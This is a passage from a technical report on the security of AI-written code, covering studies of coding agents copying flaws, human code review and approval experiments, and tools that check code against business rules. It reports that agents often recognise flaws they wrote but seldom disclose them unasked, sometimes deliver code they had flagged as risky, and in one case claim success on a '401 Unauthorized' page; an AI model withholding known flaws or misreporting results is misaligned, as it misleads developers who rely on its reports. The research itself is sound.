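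The effect was much larger in the second experiment, where the agents had to understand the surrounding code to do the task. For each of 20 tasks, Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw in one of five widely used C and C++ projects. They prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of runs with the first version and 42% with the second. Across five agents, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points. These percentages aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' scores, because Sun and colleagues counted a program as working as long as the project compiled.

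Instructions to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to 39–55 percentage points. Warnings about bugs in existing code, or a general request for good security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was always secure next to a good example, but 68% of the time next to a bad one.

Sun and colleagues then took the vulnerable C and C++ programs that three of the agents had written and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly vulnerable existing code in 76.5% of cases. But the agents seldom mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its closing message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

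The recognition rate is similar to the 79% that Blain and Noiseux measured, and neither figure accounts for false alarms. It still suggests that a separate review after the code is written would catch many copied flaws. At the shop, an AI system writing the new refund function could copy an old exchange function that never checks who owns the order. It is unclear how likely this is, because the web flaws that spread most in the first experiment were different ones: badly protected credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting.

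### Whole applications

Deng and colleagues studied finished vibe-coded applications instead of set tasks. In vibe coding, a user describes an application in ordinary language and leaves the design and the code to an AI system. The researchers found 9,041 of these applications on GitHub, counting only projects in which they could attribute at least 90% of the changes and of the lines to AI from marks the tools left. They then picked 200 at random from the web applications that were live on the internet.

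Four combinations of AI tools and instructions audited each application and produced 11,150 warnings in total. After removing duplicates and testing the rest, Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities by hand. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

Broken access control was the most common category, with 28.6% of the flaws, ahead of injection with 16.8%. If all the access-control flaws count as business-logic flaws, along with the 5.2% that Deng and colleagues attributed to insecure design, business-logic flaws make up about 34% of the total. That is well below the 54% at which replacing code checks became worthwhile in the invented example above. The true share may be higher, because the auditors didn't know the owners' private rules.

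More than half of the flaws (55.5%) came from what Deng and colleagues call "hidden security rules", requirements the user never mentioned. Their examples are storing passwords in scrambled form, checking input, and enforcing permissions on the server. Like the rule about syft's password, these apply to almost any application. Other flaws came from unfinished work. One live application let people log in with only an email address, and its code contained a note to add the password check later. Deng and colleagues worked out the causes from the code and its history, mostly without seeing what users had asked for, so the 55.5% figure depends partly on their judgement.

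They then recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and gave agents the same jobs again, three times under each of eight settings. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut the rate to 11.0%, and building security instructions into the agent cut it to 11.9%. A stronger model made no difference (26.2%). A long request full of technical detail raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agents followed the details literally and used less judgement.

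The last result suggests that fuller instructions may not by themselves make code safer. But the added detail described technology rather than what the program must refuse, so the result doesn't test written business rules. Telling the agent in advance to review its changes also helped little, with a rate of 23.8%. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study recognised most of their flaws when asked afterwards, so that may be the better time to ask, although the two studies used different programs and flaws. However, in 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent had acknowledged the risk and still delivered the insecure code.

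### Agents that plan for attacks

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do differently when their code turns out secure. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, on tasks that both solved correctly. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan for the relevant danger, by naming a specific risk and a response to it, or to test for it, by running a check on a security property.

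The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among GPT-5.6 Sol's own 166 working solutions. Passing the security test had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for the flaw that the benchmark tested and 0.20 with testing for it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But when Wang and colleagues counted security tests of any kind, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19). Checking for SQL injection does nothing about a flaw involving order numbers, and an agent may also test more on harder tasks. These correlations do not establish cause, and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled its own behaviour.

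Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on examples of secure coding, planning and security testing. The share of its programs that were both working and secure rose from 18.5% to 32.2% for web applications built from scratch, but stayed about the same for features added to existing projects (13.3% before, 12.7% after). Further training with hints about each task's flaw produced wider gains. The share rose from 7.7% to 19.2% on tasks from another benchmark, which involved kinds of weakness absent from the training.

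Hints that described an actual attack and the correct response improved the model's code more than hints that named only the category of weakness, which barely helped. This is relevant to how a team should write its rules, and it fits SRLabs's demand for a test of something the program must refuse. For the refund function, "check authorisation" would be a weak instruction and "reject Ana's request for order 10483" a stronger one, though such an exact hint nearly gives the model the answer.

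### Chosen tasks and missing baselines

Most of these rates come from tasks chosen because they invite a flaw. Many changes in an ordinary week touch nothing an attacker could use, so Claude Fable 5's failure rate of three quarters can't be taken as the share of everyday changes that contain a vulnerability. The tests can also miss flaws, because each checks for particular known ones. Deng and colleagues audited live applications instead, but these were open-source projects built almost entirely by AI, typically within about a week. A company with experienced developers and a review process may get different results.

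The prompts also contain no security instructions, which is realistic for a user who only describes what an application should do. A professional team can add such instructions to every request, and the experiments with reminders suggest that this would prevent many generic flaws, though far from all. None of the main scores accounts for the scanning or review that a code change would normally go through next.

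None of these studies had people write the same programs from the same descriptions as the models. Wu and colleagues' scenarios and Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks all start from software whose original developers made the mistake being tested. Those developers would automatically score zero, so a model's score of 25% doesn't show that it writes less secure code than people do. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's figures for web applications in general beside their own, but warn against comparing them directly because the methods and the range of software differ.

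## Experiments on people who review code and approve decisions

Many companies rely on review to catch flaws before code goes live, and industry standards and European law require some of them to check certain software and decisions.

### What the rules require

The shop takes card payments, so it must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Under Requirement 6.2.3, the shop must review its own software for vulnerabilities before release and fix any it finds. People or tools may do the review. If people do it, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the author, and a manager who neither wrote nor reviewed the code must approve the release. The requirement doesn't mention AI-written code, so it is unclear whether a developer who only prompted an agent counts as the author. GitHub's rule for Copilot bars that developer from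 approving the change.

On its own, 6.2.3 seems to permit StrongDM's ban on human code review, provided that a tool reviews the code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are non-binding guidance, are stricter. They advise against automating the whole process from writing software to deploying it, and against letting an AI system give management approvals, because it can't take responsibility for them. An AI system may advise the person who gives the approval, and that person may approve each action separately or give blanket approval in advance, depending on the risk.

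The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in use, but only "high-risk" ones, such as those that screen job applicants, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also names automation bias and requires the system's provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

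In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused $60 refund probably does not have a significant enough effect, but a refused loan could. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that the safeguards in these cases may include a right to have a human intervene.

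The card standard applies to the refund function, while the two European rules apply to decisions like those of a business agent, if the stakes are high enough. Any human check in these rules depends on the person being able to catch the error. The card standard makes this explicit by stating that the objective for manual review is a process that "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". Experiments can test whether people catch errors by giving them material with known errors and counting how many they find.

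### Programmers with an early assistant

In 2022, two teams studied whether programmers write less secure code when an AI system makes suggestions. Both used versions of Codex, the now outdated OpenAI model behind the first Copilot. The studies are still relevant because participants did a small code review each time they decided whether to keep a suggestion.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, up to two hours to complete five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. Two raters judged each answer, and the table shows the share of answers that were fully secure.

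| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code that allowed SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it. The assistant often built the command by pasting in the user's text, as in the shop's order search. However, the study is small, and each person in the unassisted group accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and allowed for the participants' experience and training, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual limit of 0.05).

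The participants' confidence is more relevant to review. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among participants with the assistant, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who answered securely. One participant, unsure whether a key had to be a prime number, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another wrote tests that checked only whether the code worked, then submitted an insecure answer that had passed them.

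This looks like automation bias, though trust may not have caused the mistakes. People who don't know that a file path can point outside the permitted folder have no reason to distrust code that doesn't check for this.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little harm from AI suggestions. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language where memory errors are easy to make and often dangerous. They again chose at random who received suggestions, and 58 students handed in code. Three of the researchers reviewed all of it together, without knowing which group had written it. They counted a bug as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

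The students with suggestions had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that suggestions raise the rate by no more than 10%, if at all. Their test supports this for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result was not quite statistically significant for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The direction of the difference also depends on the measure, as the students with suggestions had slightly more severe bugs per function (2.21 compared with 2.09).

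In the assisted group, students wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's lines were about as faulty as the students' own. Sandoval and colleagues also traced one bug in which the program stored the location of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, so it could read memory it had already released. Twenty-four assisted students had this bug in their final code. For 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion, and the other seven wrote it themselves. The model later suggested the same bug to five of those seven, which resembles the copying from nearby code that Sun and colleagues measured in current agents.

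The 24 students accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained the bug, or 23%, and every student finished with the bug in the program. They may have rejected the other suggestions for reasons other than noticing the bug, such as wanting to type the line themselves.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security on their own C task, and the harm appeared in tasks that required knowing about a safe library or an unusual attack. An assistant that picks the wrong encryption library does more damage to someone who would otherwise have looked up the right one. With a coding agent, the programmer may write none of the code and see only the finished change, so security depends more on review.

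### Reviewers and planted flaws

Code review allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can plant a flaw and see who finds it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. Most were working software engineers, and about two thirds reviewed code every day. The researchers planted two flaws in the change. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break.

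Braz and colleagues divided the reviewers into four groups. The first received no special instructions, and the second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two were told the same and also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from OWASP's guide to code review, and the other had seven chosen to fit the code change under review.

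| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count, 28 of 41, gives 68%.)

Only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the password in the log. That person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs. The others most often explained that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. A few thought finding such flaws wasn't their job, and one assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

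Braz and colleagues report that reviewers given one sentence of instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure compares odds, the number of flaws found for each one missed. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though both contained questions about the two planted flaws. Among reviewers who had the instruction but no checklist, most who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it. This may explain the result, because an instruction can direct a reviewer's attention to the password code, but a question about weak methods doesn't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is one.

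Instructions also matter when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 students had to write code to store passwords. Of the 20 whose task description didn't mention security, none stored them securely. Of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved at least some security. Adding a request for secure code had a similar effect on most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested this way.

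The top row of the table should worry a company that relies on human review, because that group's instructions resemble a request to "please review this". Adding a second reader helps little. If each of two readers has a 3% chance of noticing the password in the log, and their misses are independent, the pair will find it about 6% of the time. With the security instruction, the pair would find it 71% of the time. The manager's approval that the card standard requires therefore does little to improve detection if the manager also reads for general quality.

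These rates may be higher or lower than in ordinary work. The participants were volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it. Those who did may have been more interested in code review than most. On the other hand, they didn't know the program, had no colleague to ask and couldn't run any code. The table also leaves out false alarms, and it doesn't show whether the instructed reviewers missed other faults because they were focusing on security.

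### A flaw without a familiar attack

Both of those flaws are generic, but an earlier experiment included one that is closer to a broken business rule. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. Some received a version with an SQL injection flaw. The other version accepted a quantity from the user without checking its limits, so a negative number benefited the user in a way the company didn't intend.

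The shop's refund function has the same gap. If Ana asks for a refund of −$100, the amount is less than both what she paid and $200, so the request passes both comparisons. Suppose the payment system ignores negative amounts, but the shop still adds them to its running total of refunds on the order. The total is now −$100, so Ana can collect $100 more than she paid. The first of the shop's three rules forbids this, and the line in the function meant to enforce it looks right.

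Both flaws were visible in the changed code, and checking the user's input would have fixed either one. But participants found SQL injection far more readily. Braz and colleagues attribute this to its familiar pattern, since textbooks use pasted-together SQL commands as the standard example of an attack. Reviewers haven't learned to be suspicious of a number of vacation days, so they have to think of that attack themselves.

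After the first review, the researchers told all participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without describing it, and let those who had missed it look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never did. After the warning, participants knew that the roughly 140 lines of code contained a flaw, whereas working reviewers get no such assurance and have to consider that there may be nothing to find.

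The comparison rests on one example of each flaw, and a different quantity check might have been easier to spot. It still complicates the case for moving people from code to business rules. The flaws that tools are least able to find may also be the hardest for people to find, so freeing reviewers from looking for SQL injection doesn't by itself make them good at noticing negative refunds. However, the participants had to work out from the code what the program should refuse. A reviewer who is given the rule "a refund must be more than zero" only has to look for the line that enforces it. The disappointing checklists in the later experiment aren't strong evidence against this, because they listed general security questions and not the rules of the program under review.

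Researchers wrote the code change in both experiments, and neither experiment tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe an AI system wrote the code. Reviewers might read more suspiciously, or assume the system's tests had already covered the obvious cases. An experiment could show which happens by giving all reviewers the same change and varying only the name of its author.

### Approving what an agent proposes

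The person who approves refunds over $200 has a different job from the code reviewers in these experiments. Each reviewer read one change of about 150 lines, once, for researchers. The approver may decide fifty short cases a day, each with a recommendation attached, under pressure from a manager to clear the queue.

Some of this makes errors easier to catch. The approver doesn't need to know about MD5 or file paths, and the screen can show the rule beside the facts: a $350 request, a $600 order, nothing refunded so far. But the approver can catch only errors that are visible in the evidence. If the business agent misreads the customer's message and reports that the lamp arrived cracked, a person who sees only the agent's summary cannot detect the mistake. To check the decision, the approver needs the customer's own words and the photograph.

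The detection rates were measured on code and can't be applied to refunds. The effect of instructions is more likely to carry over, because it seems to come from where people direct their attention. An approver told to look for refunds on the wrong order may well find more of them than one told to process the queue. This is a prediction, because no one in these four experiments approved a business decision.

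The shop could measure automation bias by comparing two groups of approvers. Suppose it gives both groups the same 200 past refund requests, 20 of which break a rule. One group sees only the evidence. The other also sees the agent's recommendation to approve, including on the 20 bad requests. If the first group rejects 15 of the bad requests on average and the second rejects nine, the recommendation has led approvers to miss six more. Without the first group, nobody could tell whether the approvers had deferred to the agent or found the cases difficult. In Perry and colleagues' database task, which has roughly this form, one of 14 people produced the flaw unaided, compared with 12 of 33 who used a tool that often suggested it.

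A third group could test the AI Act's remedy by receiving a warning about automation bias before it starts. An instruction to watch one's own tendency to agree may be harder to act on than an instruction to look for a kind of error, as in the experiment with the two checklists. A provider can supply the awareness the Act calls for with a paragraph in the manual, but the company that uses the system largely controls whether people have time to disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this uneven division of responsibility.

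### Approval rates and catch rates

Coding agents also ask for approval, for example before they run a command, delete a file or connect to the internet. A developer who answers such requests all day may stop reading them, which people in the industry call approval fatigue. A careful developer would also approve most requests if most of them were sound, so a high approval rate doesn't prove approval fatigue.

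Take 1,000 invented refund requests, of which 980 are sound and 20 break a rule.

| Approver | Bad requests rejected (of 20) | Sound requests rejected (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches half of the bad requests and wrongly rejects a few sound ones | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects one in ten without reading | 2 | 98 | 90% |

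An approval rate doesn't show how well someone reviews. The best approver has the same rate as one who lets half of the bad refunds through, and the approver with the lowest rate, who looks the most critical, reads nothing. Acceptance rates for code have the same problem. The students in Sandoval and colleagues' study accepted 23% of buggy suggestions, but this low rate didn't keep the bug out of their programs.

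To measure how carefully people approve requests, a company has to know which requests were bad. It can plant refund requests that break a rule and, if the approver accepts one, cancel it before any money is sent. The catch rate is the share of planted requests that the approver rejects. The company also has to count the sound requests that the approver rejects, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but angers customers. To test approval of a coding agent's actions, the company might plant a request to send the project's passwords to an unknown address, using a copy of the project that contains fake passwords.

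Fatigue would appear as a catch rate that falls as the day's requests accumulate, but the approval rate might barely change. If 2% of requests are bad, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% raises the approval rate by less than one percentage point. The card standard's guidance assumes that code review causes fatigue. It calls reviewing "a tiring process" and recommends reviewing small amounts of code at a time and doing some monitoring of each reviewer's workload. None of the four experiments measured fatigue, because the reviewers saw a single change and the programmers worked on one short set of tasks or at their own pace over two weeks.

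Planted errors also have limits. If an approver rejects 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the approver's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Planting more errors narrows that range but also makes bad requests more common than normal, and people who see one every hour may stay more alert than people who see one a month. The planted refunds must also resemble real mistakes, because an approver who stops a $9,000 refund on a $60 lamp may still approve a third request for $200 on a $600 order.

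## Tests of automated tools that check code against business rules

An automated tool needs the shop's rules before it can check the refund function against them. It can infer the rules from the program, take them from similar programs, or use rules that a person has written down. Researchers have tested all three kinds of tool, which differ in how many flaws they find and how much work they leave for people.

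### Agents that infer the rule

AnonVul, the benchmark that includes the Graylog flaw, tests whether AI agents can work out a rule without being told it. Yang and colleagues built it from 132 business-logic vulnerabilities in open-source software that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. For each vulnerability, an agent receives the address of a running copy of the software, a login, and the instruction to look for logic vulnerabilities, but it isn't told which flaw the copy contains.

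Yang and colleagues replayed a known attack to test the Graylog oracle, which compares the person who requested a token with the token's owner. The oracle had to report the attack on the faulty version, but report nothing when the attack ran on the repaired version or when users created tokens for themselves. Most of the other oracles compare stored data before and after an attempted attack, or check a reply for protected information.

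A model might recognise Graylog and recall the published flaw instead of finding it. Yang and colleagues therefore renamed the program "operations-console", changed the address for token requests and disguised 13 other details, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows.

Six systems each made two attempts at every flaw, one with only the running application and one with the source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. The table gives the percentage of the 132 flaws that each system found.

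| System | Running application only | With source code | Both settings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70 | 26.52 | 23.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91 | 21.21 | 18.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36 | 25.00 | 18.18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64 | 21.21 | 17.42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55 | 6.82 | 5.68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52 | 7.58 | 4.55 |

Between them, the systems found 63 of the 132 flaws and missed the other 69. The agents' success rate was 10.8 percentage points higher on flaws that depended on which user may act on which object, and 11.9 points lower on flaws in workflows. They found none of the flaws that required interpreting what something meant in its context. This fits the earlier suggestion that tools can look for a missing ownership check because nearly every application needs one. At the shop, such an agent would be more likely to find Ana's trick with the order number than her way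 around the second approver.

### Why the agents failed

Yang and colleagues sorted all 1,353 failed attempts by cause. The most common cause (34.59%) was failure to infer the rule, meaning who should be denied which action, on which object and in which state. For example, in Gitea, a program for hosting code, a collaborator with read-only access could fetch an unpublished release with a single request. GPT-5.4, working without the source code, reported four real defects in Gitea but never identified that the release was unpublished or that this collaborator shouldn't see it.

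In another 24.24% of failures, the agent lost control of the test. Spree, a program for running online shops, had a flaw similar to the one Ana uses, which let one guest read another guest's order. GLM 5.2 found the relevant code, then spent 106 steps requesting orders with invented numbers such as R123456789. It never placed an order as a second guest, which would have given it a real number to try. The remaining failures came from pursuing the wrong target (22.25%), misjudging results (14.41%) and not using evidence the agent already had (4.51%). MiniMax M2.5 misjudged a result when it claimed to have reached a protected page that showed "401 Unauthorized".

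Claude Opus 4.8, the best system, failed to infer the rule in 59.1% of its failures, while more than half of Kimi K2.6's failures were in carrying out the test. Better agents may learn to carry out the tests but still fail to infer the rules. The six systems don't establish a trend, however, because GPT-5.4, which scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6, failed mainly by pursuing the wrong target.

Yang and colleagues then restored the software's real names for 20 of the flaws, chosen to balance earlier successes and failures. The share of successful attempts rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. The names also misled some agents. Kimi K2.6 recalled old Gitea vulnerabilities and used its attempt to look for them. Across the 20 flaws, 17 attempts that had succeeded without the names failed with them.

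With the names restored, failure to infer the rule accounted for only 7 of 142 failures. Knowing the product seems to give the agent part of the missing rule, though Yang and colleagues had to guess how to classify some poorly recorded runs. The shop's refund code has no public history that could be in a model's training data, so the anonymised results better indicate how an agent would do there. However, the shop's team could give the agent its refund policy, while the agents in AnonVul were given no equivalent.

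Allowing more time and money helped little. For ten flaws that all six systems had missed, Yang and colleagues raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded, on three of the flaws. Five of the eight finished within the old limits, so a second try or a newer model may have mattered as much as the higher limits. On n8n, a workflow automation program, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 10,000 identification numbers and many familiar attacks but did not test the one permission that was missing.

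The provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so AnonVul has no result for the strongest model in the experiment. The six systems in the main test are also older than Claude Opus 5.5, which Sun and colleagues used in their study of copied flaws. Current agents may therefore do better than 23.11%.

The main test used a single run per flaw and setting, and an agent that finds a flaw once may miss it the next time. The test counts only the chosen flaw, so the four other real defects that GPT-5.4 found in Gitea did not add to its score. The same agent would look better to a company that wants it to find any useful defect than to one that wants it to check a particular rule.

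### Rules inferred from neighbouring code

When a function breaks a rule, other parts of the program can contain evidence of that rule. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from software inside a virtual machine. Clients with read-only access shouldn't be able to change this, but the function didn't check for read-only access, so such a client could set the time to zero and disrupt the service. Each line of the function was correct on its own, but similar functions in libvirt rejected read-only clients, which was evidence that this one lacked a check.

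Antaeus, the tool that Armillotta and colleagues built, looks for such gaps in programs written in C and C++. A language model first ranks the program's functions by their names and the functions they call, so that the detailed analysis covers only the most likely candidates. For each candidate, the model receives the surrounding code and a summary of what the program does, who uses it and what it has to protect. It lists the sensitive operations in the function, states what must be true for each to be safe, and marks any condition that the code doesn't meet. Antaeus then compares each warning with similar operations elsewhere in the program. If many of them also fail to meet the condition, Antaeus treats the omission as normal for the project and drops the warning.

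Armillotta and colleagues tested this on 35 programs, each with one known flaw in access control or the exposure of information. They ran every tool three times. The table counts a flaw as found if at least one run identified it with a correct explanation. The false alarm figure is the average number per run over all 35 programs.

| Method | Flaws found (of 35) | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
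| Antaeus with Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 1,732 |
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time without context | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent, searching freely | 5 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent, given Antaeus's ranking | 13 | 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, searching freely | 7 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8 as an agent, given Antaeus's ranking | 9 | 598 |

Antaeus found 20 flaws when it had both a summary of the program and the surrounding code. It found 11 without the summary, and 13 with the summary but without the surrounding code. Using GPT-5.4 as the model also lowered the count, to 14.

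Armillotta and colleagues report one confirmed flaw for roughly every 87 findings. This ratio is slightly too favorable because it compares the flaws found across three runs with the false alarms from one. An average run found about 17 flaws, which makes 100 false alarms per flaw. Armillotta and colleagues counted every finding other than the known flaw as false, so some of the false alarms they counted may be real but undocumented flaws.

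Antaeus's score of 20 out of 35 isn't comparable with the best score on AnonVul, which is far lower. Antaeus was always given the source code and the programs' real names, and it searched for only two named classes of flaw. Of the 35 flaws, 28 came from an existing public collection, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The agents in the table had the same advantage, so comparisons within the table are fairer.

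The method's last step treats a missing check as suspicious only if similar code usually has the check. In this test, the step removed a quarter of the false alarms without discarding any known flaws. But it has a weakness with AI-written code, because Sun and colleagues showed that coding agents copy missing checks from the code around them. If an agent had left the ownership check out of the shop's refund, exchange and cancellation functions, the step could classify the omission as the shop's normal practice.

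### Rules borrowed from similar programs

A tool can avoid that problem by looking at other people's programs. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Its example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. Euler let customers give away some of the tokens that secured their loans. It checked that they owned enough tokens, but not that the remaining tokens still covered the debt. An attacker could therefore push an account into default and buy its collateral cheaply. Another lending contract that Gao and colleagues examined did check that the debt was still covered before letting a customer withdraw collateral.

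LogicScan starts from 43,749 long-lived and heavily used contracts. A language model lists the checks that each function makes before it acts and translates them into a small, fixed vocabulary, so that "only the owner" and "caller is owner" count as the same rule. A separate program compares the number of checks on the list with the number in the code and sends the list back if the numbers differ. To examine a new function, LogicScan retrieves up to five functions that do the same job in the same type of contract and keeps the checks that most of them share. A model then judges whether the new function also makes those checks, even if in a different form.

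Gao and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.2%, which combines two measures. In a collection of contracts that attackers had exploited, 70 functions had business-logic flaws. LogicScan flagged 85 functions, of which 66 were among the 70. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was 66/85, or 77.6%. Its recall, the share of the flaws that it found, was 66/70, or 94.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

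F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a tool can't score well by flagging every function. It also treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad. Few companies would do the same, given how much Euler lost because of the missed flaw.

LogicScan's F1 score was 73.7% on a second collection, taken from professional audits, and 77.7% on all the flawed contracts together. GPT-5.2 working alone found 43 of the 70 flaws in the first collection and raised 192 false alarms, compared with LogicScan's 19. Unlike AnonVul, the test used well-known attacks without disguising them, so having seen them in training may have helped both LogicScan and GPT-5.2.

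Of LogicScan's 75 false alarms on these two collections, 38 came from legitimate designs that differed from the usual one. For example, most contracts for digital collectibles stop owners from naming themselves as their own agents. LogicScan flagged one contract that allowed this, although it did no harm. The method also misses flaws that build up over several steps. Gao and colleagues mention an attack on the exchange Balancer, where tiny rounding errors became profitable only after many operations.

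Comparing similar programs works well for smart contracts because many of them do the same few jobs, have public code and follow common standards. Thousands of lending contracts need the rule that Euler lacked. Comparing the shop's refund function with those of other shops would probably reveal the missing ownership check, and could also suggest that refunds shouldn't exceed the price paid. It could not supply the $200 limit, because other shops have different limits or none. If the shop lets people return gifts that somebody else ordered, the comparison might report that policy as a flaw. Voting among similar programs also helps only when most of them are right, and AI reviewers that share blind spots have the same problem.

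### Rules that people write down

The remaining option is to ask someone who knows the rule. In Anota, a tool by Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*, a developer adds short annotations to a program that state what must not happen. The prototype works for programs in Python. One of its annotations marks a point that the program must never reach while a given condition is true. With one line added, the shop's refund function would read:

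```
refund(order_number, amount):
    order = find_order(order_number)
    if amount > order.paid - order.already_refunded: reject
    if amount > 200: hold for a second person
    EXECUTION.BLOCK(order.customer != logged_in_customer)
    pay(order.original_card, amount)
```

The sign `!=` means "is not". If Ana requests a refund on order 10483, which belongs to another customer, the program commits a violation when it reaches the new line, and Anota makes it crash.

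Crashes are useful because fuzzers, which run a program repeatedly with generated inputs such as changed order numbers, look for them. Without a crash, a fuzzer can't detect that a refund to a stranger is wrong. Anota's developers tested it on 35 flaws in applications written to be insecure. A standard fuzzer combined with Anota detected all 35. Without Anota, the same fuzzer detected none, even when the developers gave it the exact inputs that trigger the flaws.

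The researchers also tried to rediscover 47 known flaws in real software. One of them spent ten working days annotating the programs, knowing the type of flaw in each but not its details. The fuzzer then ran for 24 hours per program and found 43 of the flaws. It missed one in Apache Superset, a data-analysis program, because the researcher didn't understand the permission system well enough to describe it. Another required a valid invitation link, which the fuzzer failed to produce. GLM 5.2 had similar trouble with Spree's order numbers. The refund function would pose the same problem, because the annotation reports a flaw only if the fuzzer happens to request a real order that belongs to someone else.

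Wang and colleagues then reported 22 new flaws in popular, actively maintained projects, and 17 of these flaws have received CVEs. Writing the annotations took about an hour per project. The researchers mention only two false alarms, both of which arose because they hadn't fully understood the projects.

The Anota paper defines business logic more broadly than this report does for the refund function, and counts 27 of MITRE's 40 most dangerous weaknesses under it. Of the 22 new flaws, 12 were found through annotations that track where sensitive data goes, such as into a log file. Another 9 were found through limits on what a program may ask of the operating system, such as which files it may open. Only one was found through an annotation about access to an object within the program. Among the known flaws, Anota found 8 of the 11 that concerned who may do what. There is therefore less evidence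 that Anota works for rules like the shop's than the totals suggest.

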